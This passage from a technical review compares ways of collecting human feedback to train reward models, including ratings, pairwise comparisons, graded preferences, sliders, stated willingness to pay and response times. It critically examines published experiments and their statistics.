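| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task and took less time. The gap was largest in the distance task, where scoring did barely better than guessing.

The median times are not directly comparable, because workers who compared had half as many questions to answer. Ten photographs meant ten ages to estimate but only five pairs to judge. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) re-analyses six of the tasks and gives response counts that confirm this. Dividing the median times by the number of questions gives about 10 seconds per comparison and 19 per score for distances, and 36 and 66 for spelling mistakes. For ages and piano notes, the two formats are nearly equal. A comparison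 took slightly longer than a score for image relevance, and much longer for taglines, at about 50 seconds against 34. Workers therefore got through a set of items faster by comparing, but they gave half as many answers, and each answer was clearly quicker only when scoring meant estimating miles or counting spelling mistakes.

### Why scores can lose information

The scores for two items show which is higher, but the scores can't be recovered from the comparison, so scores may seem at least as informative as comparisons. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, appears to confirm this. It states that no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever produced the data.

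The theorem would apply if people compared two items by scoring each one in their heads and then reporting which score was higher. The comparison would then be calculated from the scores and could not be more informative than they are. But the workers' direct comparisons contained fewer errors than the comparisons computed from scores, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by scoring first. For example, someone may not know how many miles separate Boston and Philadelphia but still know that New York and Los Angeles are farther apart.

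Rounding may explain part of the gap. A worker who thinks one paragraph has slightly more spelling mistakes than another may still give both the same number. Rounding is an unlikely explanation for the distance task, where workers could enter any number of miles.

A lower error rate per answer doesn't yet make comparison the better format, because a score carries more detail than a choice between two items. Theorem 1 in the same paper weighs these effects against each other. It assumes that a score equals an item's true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ_s. For comparisons, it assumes that a person perceives the true difference between two items plus noise with standard deviation σ_c, and reports only which item came out ahead. This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. For a large number n of answers about d items, the average squared error per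 item, using the best possible method in the worst case, is:

scores: σ_s² × d/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ × σ_c² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_c² × d/n

κ is always below one quarter, and it shrinks as the largest possible true value grows relative to the noise. Both errors are proportional to d/n, so collecting more answers reduces them by the same factor. Scores are certain to give a larger error than comparisons only when σ_s is more than √5/κ times σ_c, a factor of at least nine.

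The bounds leave a wide range of noise levels in which either format could be better. If true values lie between −1 and 1 and σ_c is 2, κ is about 0.13. Comparisons are then certain to do better only if σ_s is above 33, and scores only if it is below 0.02. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the noise in a small trial and using the bounds to choose a format, but few trials would find a noise level outside a range this wide. They acknowledge that their bounds for comparisons are loose when the noise is low.

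Their own data is a more practical guide. For three tasks, they repeatedly drew five workers from each format and estimated the true values from those workers' answers. They measured the squared error after rescaling all values to between −1 and 1. They also compared the estimated order with the true one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
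|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons recovered the order better than scores did in all three tasks, even though five workers making comparisons gave half as many answers as five workers giving scores. Comparisons were clearly better at recovering the sizes of the values only for distances. For piano notes, the difference was small compared with how much it varied between draws, and for spelling mistakes, scores did slightly better.

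### How far these results carry over to text

Five of the seven tasks had one true numerical answer, and none involved weighing the attributes of a long text. A rating of a medical answer can't be checked against a true value the way an estimate of a distance in miles can. The most similar tasks were judging taglines on originality, clarity and relevance together, and judging search results. For these two tasks, the "error" is the share of answers that conflicted with other workers' answers, so it measures agreement rather than accuracy. The advantage of comparing was also small in these two tasks, at 2 and 5 percentage points.

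Rastogi and colleagues tested whether direct comparisons and comparisons computed from scores follow the same pattern. They measured the difference between the two sets of answers, then repeatedly shuffled answers between the sets to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large. Across 2,017 direct and 1,671 computed comparisons from six tasks, the difference was significant (p = 0.003). Among the individual tasks, however, only the age task reached significance (p = 0.001). The tagline task had the next lowest p-value (p = 0.083), and the search results task had p = 0.187.

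The test found no significant difference between the formats on the distance task (p = 0.75), despite error rates of 17 and 46 percent. The test doesn't use the correct answers. If workers' comparisons were spread over all 120 possible pairs of items, the test also had only three or four answers per pair in each format, which may be too few. The re-analysis supports the claim that people compare and score differently, but it cannot show which format is closer to what they think.

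### Reversals and ties in judgments of text

Testing the two formats on text requires judgments in both formats on the same prompts and responses. Bansal and colleagues collected such data on the outputs of Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently of those ratings, compared pairs of the same responses, with ties allowed. A rating of 5 for response 1 and 4 for response 2 implies that response 1 wins, and equal ratings imply a tie.

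For human annotators, the two formats gave different results in 59.4 percent of 500 pairs. The paper's text gives 58 percent, but its tables show that this is the figure for the AI annotator, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the disagreement involves ties rather than different winners.

| Result for the same pair | Human annotators | AI annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats give the same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
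| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats give opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did (40.8 percent against 30.9 percent for humans), which is expected when most ratings fall near the top of the scale. Reversals were less common, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34 percent of the human cases.

Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Scoring the table above the same way gives 40.6 plus half of 45.0, or 63.1 percent, so ratings matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. The two figures may rest on different numbers of annotators per label,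 so they aren't strictly equivalent, but they make the headline figure weak evidence that the format itself changed people's judgments.

The annotators' explanations don't show a consistent bias either. The paper's abstract describes annotators who rated denser responses higher but put accuracy first when comparing. In the main text's example, people who compared the responses favoured the denser one, while people who rated them gave it a lower score. Reversals were more common between responses of similar quality, where a small shift in attention could change the result.

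### Does the evaluation favour its own format?

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments because they had too few human ones. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human annotators compared these picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When the annotators compared responses, Alpaca-7B won 33.9 percent of the time without a reward model, 39.2 percent with the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1 percent with the one trained on comparisons. When they rated responses instead, the gains over Alpaca-7B without a reward model were 5.0 points with the reward model trained on ratings and 4.3 points with the one trained on comparisons.

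Training on comparisons was ahead by 5.9 points when people compared responses, but training on ratings was ahead by only 0.7 points when people rated them, which is well within chance for 553 instructions. This supports only half of the researchers' conclusion that an evaluation favours whichever format it shares with the training data. A more cautious conclusion is that an advantage visible in comparisons disappeared in ratings. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator. It was also similar when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, which suggests that the difference comes from the judgments and not from the loss.

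Ratings also cost less than comparisons in the experiment. Rating five responses to a prompt takes five judgments, while comparing every pair takes ten. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments cost 150 dollars for ratings and 600 for comparisons, partly because the researchers submitted every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the response that came first.

### Matched human data at a larger scale

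The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset of Wang and colleagues contains enough human ratings and pairwise choices to train reward models on each. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and several narrower attributes, then chose the better response and marked how much better it was. The helpfulness rating is the closest thing in the data to an overall judgment. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers removed pairs with too much disagreement or no clear preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

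The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. Ratings and preferences agreed far more closely than in the data of Bansal and colleagues, but the design encouraged this. The same annotators rated both responses and then compared them, with both in view throughout, and someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. Since the ratings were not separate evaluations in Hsee's sense, the correlation doesn't show whether people would have rated a response differently on its own.

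Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5 percent still showed what the researchers call a consistent preference. They take this as evidence that comparison can separate responses that a five-point scale cannot. However, annotators could not call two valid responses equally good, so chance alone can create a preference. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number. Suppose all annotators are indifferent and choose "slightly better" for one side at random. The pair counts as having a preference if the three retained judgments favor the same side, which happens 25 percent of the time with three annotators, 62.5 percent with four and always with five.

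Indifferent annotators could therefore produce a figure of 45.5 percent. Averaging and rounding can also create tied ratings, since averages of 3.3 and 2.7 both round to 3. Some of the equally rated pairs probably contain a real difference, but showing this would require a second group of annotators to pick the same winners.

### Reward models from ratings and from comparisons

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of data, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model succeeds on a prompt if it gives the better response the higher score.

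| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |

Training on ratings scored 1.5 points higher overall than training on comparisons, even though RewardBench itself consists of comparisons. Ratings did better on safety and on hard chat, which requires telling a great response from a good one, while comparisons did better on reasoning. Further training on plain comparisons didn't improve a model that had already learned from ratings. Comparisons caught up, at 92.7, only when the loss also used the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators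 recorded.

This is the best evidence that ratings can train a reward model as well as comparisons can, but it comes from one dataset and one benchmark, without margins of error. The annotators also saw a second response next to the one they were rating, so the result may not hold for responses rated on their own. The researchers mention that in early experiments, comparisons computed from ratings trained Bradley–Terry models rather poorly, although they give no figures. A developer who plans to use the Bradley–Terry loss should probably collect comparisons directly.

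### Ratings in reinforcement learning for robots

Researchers have also used ratings to train simulated robots, the setting in which Christiano and colleagues first applied pairwise comparisons. White and colleagues showed people one clip at a time and asked for a class, such as "bad" or "good". Their method adds up the rewards that the model predicts over a clip and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. It then places boundaries b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on along this range, and assumes that a clip with predicted total R falls in class i with a probability proportional to:

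e^(−k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁))

This probability is largest when R lies midway between the two boundaries of the class. The constant k reflects how consistent people are. With two classes, a boundary at 0.7 and k = 30, a clip with R = 0.8 has a 95 percent chance of being labeled "good". The loss is the same as for the Bradley–Terry model, except that the class the person chose replaces the chosen response.

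The method sets the boundaries so that the model assigns as many clips to each class as the person did, rather than fixing them in advance. If a strict person calls 70 of 100 clips bad, the boundary moves up. This deals with one form of the personal-scale problem, but only if the model learns from one person at a time, as in the study. A text project with dozens of annotators would need separate boundaries for each annotator.

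In the study, 20 people each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order and with only two rating classes. On the two tasks with a measurable goal, robots that learned from ratings did about as well as, or better than, those that learned from comparisons. Participants made 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding, although they liked both formats equally. As in the Mechanical Turk tasks, though, each comparison covers two items, so people judged more clips a minute by comparing (about 17) than by rating. With six or seven people per task, the study can't detect small differences in performance.

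### Using only the order of the ratings

The method of White and colleagues pulls every clip in a class towards the same predicted total reward, so the best and the worst "good" clips get similar rewards. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can exclude the person's true reward function, even if the person never makes a mistake. Their alternative, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total reward and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its class.

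Suppose three clips belong to classes 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model predicts totals of 1.2, 3.0 and 2.5. Their ranks are 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is (0² + 1² + 1²)/3, or about 0.67. The loss falls to zero once the third clip's total exceeds the second's, even slightly. Ordinary ranks change only when two totals swap places, so they provide no useful gradient for training, and R4 uses a smoothed version instead. If the ratings contain no errors, a reward function minimizes the loss exactly when it places every clip above all clips from lower classes.

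R4 therefore doesn't use the distances between points on the scale, so it doesn't need to assume that the steps are equal. It uses ratings as a source of many ordered pairs. Sorting 100 clips into five classes of 20 orders 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs, whereas 100 comparisons directly order only 100. The 4,000 pairs aren't independent, since one careless rating affects 80 of them. Ratings of text are also harder to turn into ordered pairs. The robot clips all show attempts at the same task, but text responses with different ratings often answer different prompts, and it isn't clear that a 5 for a poem should rank above a 4 for a medical answer.

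Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with the eight people who chose how many points their rating scale had. Each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two robot tasks. Some gave a particular rating to only one clip, and people often gave different ratings to clips that the simulator's reward function scored about equally. Robots trained with R4 still learned faster and scored higher than those trained with the method of White and colleagues (p < 0.006). The participants rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

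None of the eight people in the study compared clips, so it doesn't show that ratings are better or easier than comparisons. The evidence for that claim comes from simulations in six environments, where R4 matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons. A program derived the ratings from the true reward, so they had no personal scales, drift or bunching at the top. The simulations also counted one rating and one comparison as equal effort, although a person has to watch two clips to make a comparison and only one to give a rating.

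### How many points a scale needs

A scale with more points can record smaller differences, but people may not use the extra points consistently. In a test by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot. Scales with three to seven points led to better results than scales with two or eight, but the test had only one rater and three runs per scale. In simulations without human error, more points helped on one task and hurt on another. White and colleagues suspect this was due to where they had drawn the boundaries between rating classes.

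The benefit of a finer scale also depends on how a developer combines the ratings. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers used two methods to predict the distribution of 19 people's answers from the answers of up to 20 others. One method adjusted the smaller group's proportions slightly towards a prior guess. The other used a model trained on both groups' answers to earlier questions.

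The trained model had almost no advantage over simple averaging when there were only two possible answers. It needed about 44 percent fewer people to match simple averaging on a 5-point scale, and about 54 percent fewer on the full 11-point scale. Where simple averaging requires 20 people, the trained model would need about 11 on the 5-point scale and about 9 on the 11-point scale.

Simple averaging discards part of each answer. To estimate how many people in a population would rate a response 2 or lower out of 5, it counts the people in the sample who did so and ignores whether the rest chose 3 or 5. A trained model can learn that many 3s in a small sample make 2s more likely in the wider population. Predicting the full distribution of ratings also preserves disagreement that a squared-error loss averages out, so ten 5s remain distinct from an even split of 3s and 7s.

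The savings exclude the earlier questions that a larger group had to answer to train the model. Kagrecha and colleagues also derived their coarser scales from the 11-point answers instead of asking the questions again, so their result concerns how much information a fine scale can hold. They did not test whether people would answer a 5-point question more carefully than an 11-point one.

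## Measuring how strongly one response is preferred

An annotator can give two responses the same rating despite preferring one of them, and two annotators can give different ratings to responses they like equally. In a graded comparison, annotators directly judge how much better one response is than the other. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had annotators mark either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other.

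The instructions linked these grades to particular faults. Annotators were supposed to choose "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting, and "much better" if, for example, only one response was correct. This helps annotators use the grades consistently, but it also means a grade partly reflects how much the developer cares about each fault.

### Two losses that use strength

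Let m be the strength of a preference, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let σ be the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Wang and colleagues compared two ways of adding m to the Bradley–Terry loss:

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The margin loss from *Llama 2* subtracts the strength from the gap between the two scores. A "much better" response must therefore lead by well over 3 points before its loss is small. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength, so a "much better" pair has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" pair.

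Suppose an annotator prefers medical answer A to answer B, and the reward model gives A 4.0 and B 3.6, a gap of 0.4. The last column shows the losses after training has widened the gap to 3.

| Loss | "Slightly better", gap 0.4 | "Much better", gap 0.4 | "Much better", gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 1.04 | 2.67 | 0.69 |
| Scaled | 0.51 | 1.54 | 0.15 |

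At a gap of 3, the scaled loss has almost stopped changing the scores, while the margin loss still pushes them apart. Wang and colleagues suspect that high losses on pairs the model already orders correctly can undo what it has learned.

The two losses also handle disagreement differently. Suppose 60 annotators mark A as slightly better and 40 mark B as much better. The regular loss puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and the margin loss puts A ahead by almost the same amount, 0.40. The scaled loss counts each vote for B three times, so B leads by ln(120/60), or about 0.69. This may be the right result if B's supporters noticed a dangerous error in A, but it depends on the arbitrary choice of 1, 2 and 3 as strengths. B leads whenever "much better" counts for more than one and a half times as much as "slightly better", and the annotators' labels don't show whether it should.

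### Results for graded comparisons

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each loss, starting from either Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or a reward model that had been trained on ratings and scored 93.0 on RewardBench.

| Loss | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best in both columns and was the only one to improve on ratings alone. When Wang and colleagues derived the strengths from differences between ratings, the score was 92.9, so the graded comparisons seem to contain information that the ratings lack. But the differences are small, and for each loss they reported whichever of four saved versions did best on RewardBench itself.

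RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher score, so these results don't show that the gaps between scores became more accurate. The scaled loss may instead have helped by reducing the influence of annotation errors, since it gives more weight to pairs where one response is much better, and annotators make fewer mistakes on those pairs.

The gain also largely disappeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO treats β log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)] as the score of a response, where π is the model in training and π₀ its starting version, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between two such scores. Models trained with the regular, margin and scaled versions of this loss scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with margins of error of nearly 3 points. On this benchmark,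 an AI annotator compares a model's responses to 500 difficult prompts with those of GPT-4.

Annotators also found it hard to agree on preference strength. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The raw judgments scored 0.489. Removing outlying judgments and disputed pairs raised this to 0.843. Much of the increase is automatic, because the answers left after removing outliers naturally agree more. But the filtering also improved the reward model, which scored 92.3 on RewardBench with no filtering, 92.7 when the researchers removed only outlying judgments, and 93.7 when they also removed disputed pairs.

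### Sliders between two options

A slider allows more than three grades of preference. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people compare two robot paths by moving a slider between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no preference. They assume the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward between the paths, until the difference is large enough that the person pushes the slider all the way. They also assume the reward is a weighted sum of known attributes, so the aim is to find the weights.

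For the medical answers, a plain choice of A shows only that 2w₁ − w₂ − 3w₃ is above zero, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on accuracy, clarity and tone. If an annotator prefers A by 0.4 points and pushes the slider to the end at a gap of 2 points, they will place it at 0.2 for these answers. This shows that 2w₁ − w₂ − 3w₃ = 0.4. The possible weights now lie on a line instead of filling an area, and a second pair with a different trade-off would determine them exactly. In practice, real answers contain errors, and a third pair is necessary because nobody knows the gap at which a given person reaches the end of the slider.

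Wilde and colleagues first simulated drivers with ten attributes and compared the slider with a choice that allowed ties. They measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. After 20 questions, the slider scored 0.86 and the choice scored 0.77 when the program picked the most informative questions. When it picked questions at random, the slider scored 0.75 and the choice 0.64.

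They then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot arm learned how to serve a drink. Each person answered ten questions in each format. Reward functions learned from slider answers predicted ten further slider answers better than those learned from choices (p < 0.001), but this test used the slider's own format. When participants watched the path the robot had learned and rated how well it fitted their preferences, their ratings did not differ significantly between the formats. Participants found choosing slightly easier than using the slider (p < 0.01) and did not find the slider more expressive.

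Noise in people's answers may explain the gap between simulation and practice. In the simulation, the standard deviation of errors in slider position was 0.1. Based on pilot trials, the researchers used 0.35 for the human studies, which is over a third of the distance from the neutral position to either end.

### Why choices alone cannot identify the better model

A noisy measure of strength might still be worth collecting if a developer can't do without it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this is the case. Their argument has four premises:

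1. The developer wants the model it prefers overall, which may not be the one that wins on the most prompts.
2. Training involves trade-offs, because improving the response to one prompt can worsen the response to another.
3. Two people can agree about which response to every prompt is better and still prefer different models, because they weigh the prompts differently.
4. Ordinal comparisons between responses to the same prompt record only the choices, on which these two people agree.

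So no training method can always find the preferred model from such comparisons, however many it has. The proof uses two models that respond identically except on two prompts, say a medical question and a request for a birthday poem. Model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 the better poem. One developer cares more about medicine and prefers model 1, while another cares more about poetry and prefers model 2. Both would choose the same medical answer and the same poem, so their datasets are identical. A training method must therefore produce the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

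Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the practical danger with three prompts. Model A corrects a serious medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and model B makes a small improvement worth 0.2 on each of the other two. B wins on two of the three prompts, although A is better by 99.6 in total.

Some direct evidence supports the second premise. Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO and tracked its loss on 100 test examples. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

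In their first premise, Whitfill and Slocum represent a preference between models as a sum of values across prompts. This requires the strong assumption that the value of one improvement doesn't depend on how the model responds to other prompts. The assumption might fail for a company that expects a single scandal to ruin its product, because fixing some dangerous answers would gain it little if even one remained. The impossibility proof still holds, since a more complicated preference would be even harder to infer, but their proposed solution relies on adding up the values.

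The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. If people's choices are noisy, the Bradley–Terry model can infer how strongly they prefer a response from how often they pick it. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency is a poor guide to strength, since people can agree as much about a spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice. They add that most datasets contain only one choice per pair, so there is no frequency to measure. A reward model can partly make up for the missing choices by pooling similar pairs, but frequency would still be a poor guide to strength.

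The theorem rules out comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't show that annotators have to supply numbers. An annotator could also say which of two improvements matters more, such as getting the better medical answer or getting the better poem. That judgment is still ordinal, and it would separate the two developers in the proof. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that under reasonable assumptions, rankings of this kind determine all the values except for the zero point and the unit.

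### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum chose to ask for numbers, using a question from economics about willingness to pay. The annotator first picks the better response and then states the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money and accept the worse response. If w is the amount, the reward model's loss is:

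loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

Suppose an annotator would pay $3 to get medical answer A instead of B, and the reward model's gap is 0.4. The loss is (0.4 − 3)², or 6.76, and it falls to zero when the gap reaches 3. The margin and scaled losses have no target gap for a single pair and always shrink as the gap widens. If 60 annotators would pay $1 for A and 40 would pay $3 for B, the fitted gap is the average, which puts B ahead by $0.60.

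Averages and sums of this kind make sense only if money measures value linearly, meaning that a $5 improvement is worth as much as five $1 improvements. Whitfill and Slocum assume this throughout. They consider it an advantage over ratings, because a response rated 5 isn't assumed to be five times as good as one rated 1. They prove that their method always finds the preferred model if money is linear and there is enough data to cover every prompt and response. The linearity assumption is reasonable for small sums, but less so for improvements that might prevent serious harm, because people's budgets limit what they offer for them.

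Five annotators made more than 25,000 judgments on prompts and responses from Chatbot Arena and an earlier Anthropic dataset. They reported that stating an amount made each judgment take about 6 to 10 percent longer. Instead of answering in money, some annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The resulting dataset combines both kinds of answers.

Nobody had to pay, so annotators had no financial reason to state their amounts accurately. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues to argue that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. Their method only needs the relative sizes of the amounts to be right, so if everyone doubled every amount, the best model would stay the same. The amounts would mislead if people exaggerated more for some attributes than for others, for example by promising a lot for safety because it sounds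 responsible. Naming a price can also change how people weigh attributes, as it did in the experiments with gambles, and this could happen even with real money.

Combining amounts from different annotators is a bigger problem. Some people state larger amounts than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all values by a constant leaves the preferred model unchanged. But the theorem applies to one person's values, and dividing different people's values by different constants can change the result. Suppose one annotator judges medical answers, with amounts that typically vary by $20, and another judges replies to greetings, with amounts that vary by $1. After the correction, a typical improvement to a medical answer counts no more than a typical improvement to a greeting. That is correct if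 the first annotator just states larger amounts for equally important improvements, but wrong if the medical answers matter more. We can't tell which is true from the training data, because no two annotators judged the same pair. Giving all annotators a similar mix of prompts would largely avoid the problem.

### Did the payments lead to better models?

In one of several checks before training any models for comparison, Whitfill and Slocum found that the stated amounts had a more peaked distribution than the logistic curve. They take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but that model assumes a logistic curve only for the random variation in judgments of a single pair. It makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary across thousands of pairs.

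They also trained one model on amounts and one on plain choices, then measured how well the difference between each model's scores for two responses predicted the amounts for new pairs. The model trained on amounts had 56 percent lower squared error. This comparison favours that model, because it was trained to minimise this error, while plain choices contain no information about the scale of the amounts. Correlation between the predictions and the amounts would have been a fairer measure, since it ignores scale.

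The most convincing experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose the better response to each prompt, stated how much the improvement was worth, and then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers used either the choices or the amounts to pick a model from each pair. When they used the amounts, the annotator liked the picked model at least as much as the other in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent when they used the choices.

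The two methods favoured different models in only 48 cases. The amounts were right in 44 of these and the choices in 16. These counts overlap because both methods were counted as right when the annotator was indifferent between the models, which implies 12 such cases. In the other 36, the amounts were right 32 times and the choices 4 times, a clear advantage for the amounts. The test checked both methods against the annotators' verdicts on whole models instead of against more amounts. But annotators who had just written down three amounts may have added them up to reach those verdicts, which would make the amounts look more accurate than they are. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment in a pilot and expanded this one after promising results.

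The second experiment was a simulation in which a reward model stood in for the human and scored pairs of responses from a large public dataset. One copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, was trained on the exact difference between the two scores in each pair, using a version of DPO with the squared-error loss. A second copy was trained only on which response scored higher. Judged by the reward model's scores, the first copy's average improvement over the starting model was 50 percent larger than the second's. The first copy also did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after 14,000.

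Whitfill and Slocum conclude that their method would still perform better with a tenth of the data, although the steps they mention correspond to a seventh. More importantly, the simulation gave their method ideal conditions, because the gaps contained no human error and the same reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results. The simulation also always ordered the responses correctly, so DPO had less information about the size of the gaps than it would get from real, noisier choices.

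In the last experiment, both copies of Mistral-7B learned from the human data. The first five rows of the table show how often each model scored the annotator's preferred response higher.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, all counting equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| New pairs, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| New pairs, weighted by importance (AI annotator) | 46.0% | 49.0% |
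| New pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| New pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

When all pairs count equally, the two models are almost equally accurate and barely better than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum expected similar accuracy because their method is meant to get the important pairs right rather than more pairs. The second row fits this explanation, but it weights pairs by the same kind of label that the second model trained on. The third row instead uses separate judgments of importance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There, the model that learned from amounts is 3 points ahead, but both models do worse than guessing. On Arena-Hard, the win rates correspond to roughly 30 wins and 19 wins out of 500, a difference that chance could easily produce.

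The results also depend heavily on β, which sets how close each model stays to its starting version. The table uses β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the model trained on amounts matched 65 percent of the new choices, and the model trained on plain choices matched 50 percent. At β = 0.25, both matched only 34 percent. Whitfill and Slocum consider their method robust because it never did worse than DPO on these measures. But raising β lowered the first model's agreement by 31 points, which is much larger than the differences in the table and suggests that the training was unstable.

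### Response time

Developers can also look for signs of preference strength in how people behave while they compare responses, without asking an extra question. In the judgments of tilted bars that Xing analysed, people took longer when the options were close. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) explains this pattern with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. The model assumes that people accumulate evidence while they deliberate. The total fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, and the person chooses when it reaches the boundary for either option.

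If the boundaries are at 1 and −1 and the difference in reward is r, the model gives:

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

average time = tanh(r) / r

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap doubled. In the second, tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as r grows, so large gaps lead to quick decisions. Time is in the model's own units.

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
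|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69.0% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |

It is hard to tell a reward difference of 3 from one of 6 using choices alone, since people almost always pick the better option in both cases. But on average they decide in half the time when the difference is 6. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, the error from using only choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly.

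Their method uses the fact that r equals the average choice divided by the average time, if we record a choice as 1 or −1. Since each pair usually has only one choice and one time, a model has to estimate the average time t, and a mistake in t would distort r. The simple loss is (Y − r × t)², where Y is the choice. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction based on the actual time T and a rough first estimate of the difference in reward, q:

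loss = (Y − (T − t) × q − r × t)²

Suppose the estimated time is 10 percent too long and the first estimate of the reward is 20 percent too high. The simple loss makes r about 9 percent too low, whereas the corrected loss makes it only about 2 percent too high, because its error is roughly the product of the two mistakes.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to a different task, in which a reward model must adapt to a new kind of person from a few examples, without further training. It proves that choices alone are not always enough for this, and that choices and response times together are. The second proof assumes several independent annotators who share exactly the same reward function.

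Both works assume that response time reflects deliberation. Sawarni and colleagues allow for a fixed delay while a person takes in the options, and acknowledge that with language this delay may depend on the text. They tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. Text is harder because reading two 300-word answers takes about two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, while the decision itself may take a few seconds. A small change in reading speed could hide the difference between an easy decision and a hard one.

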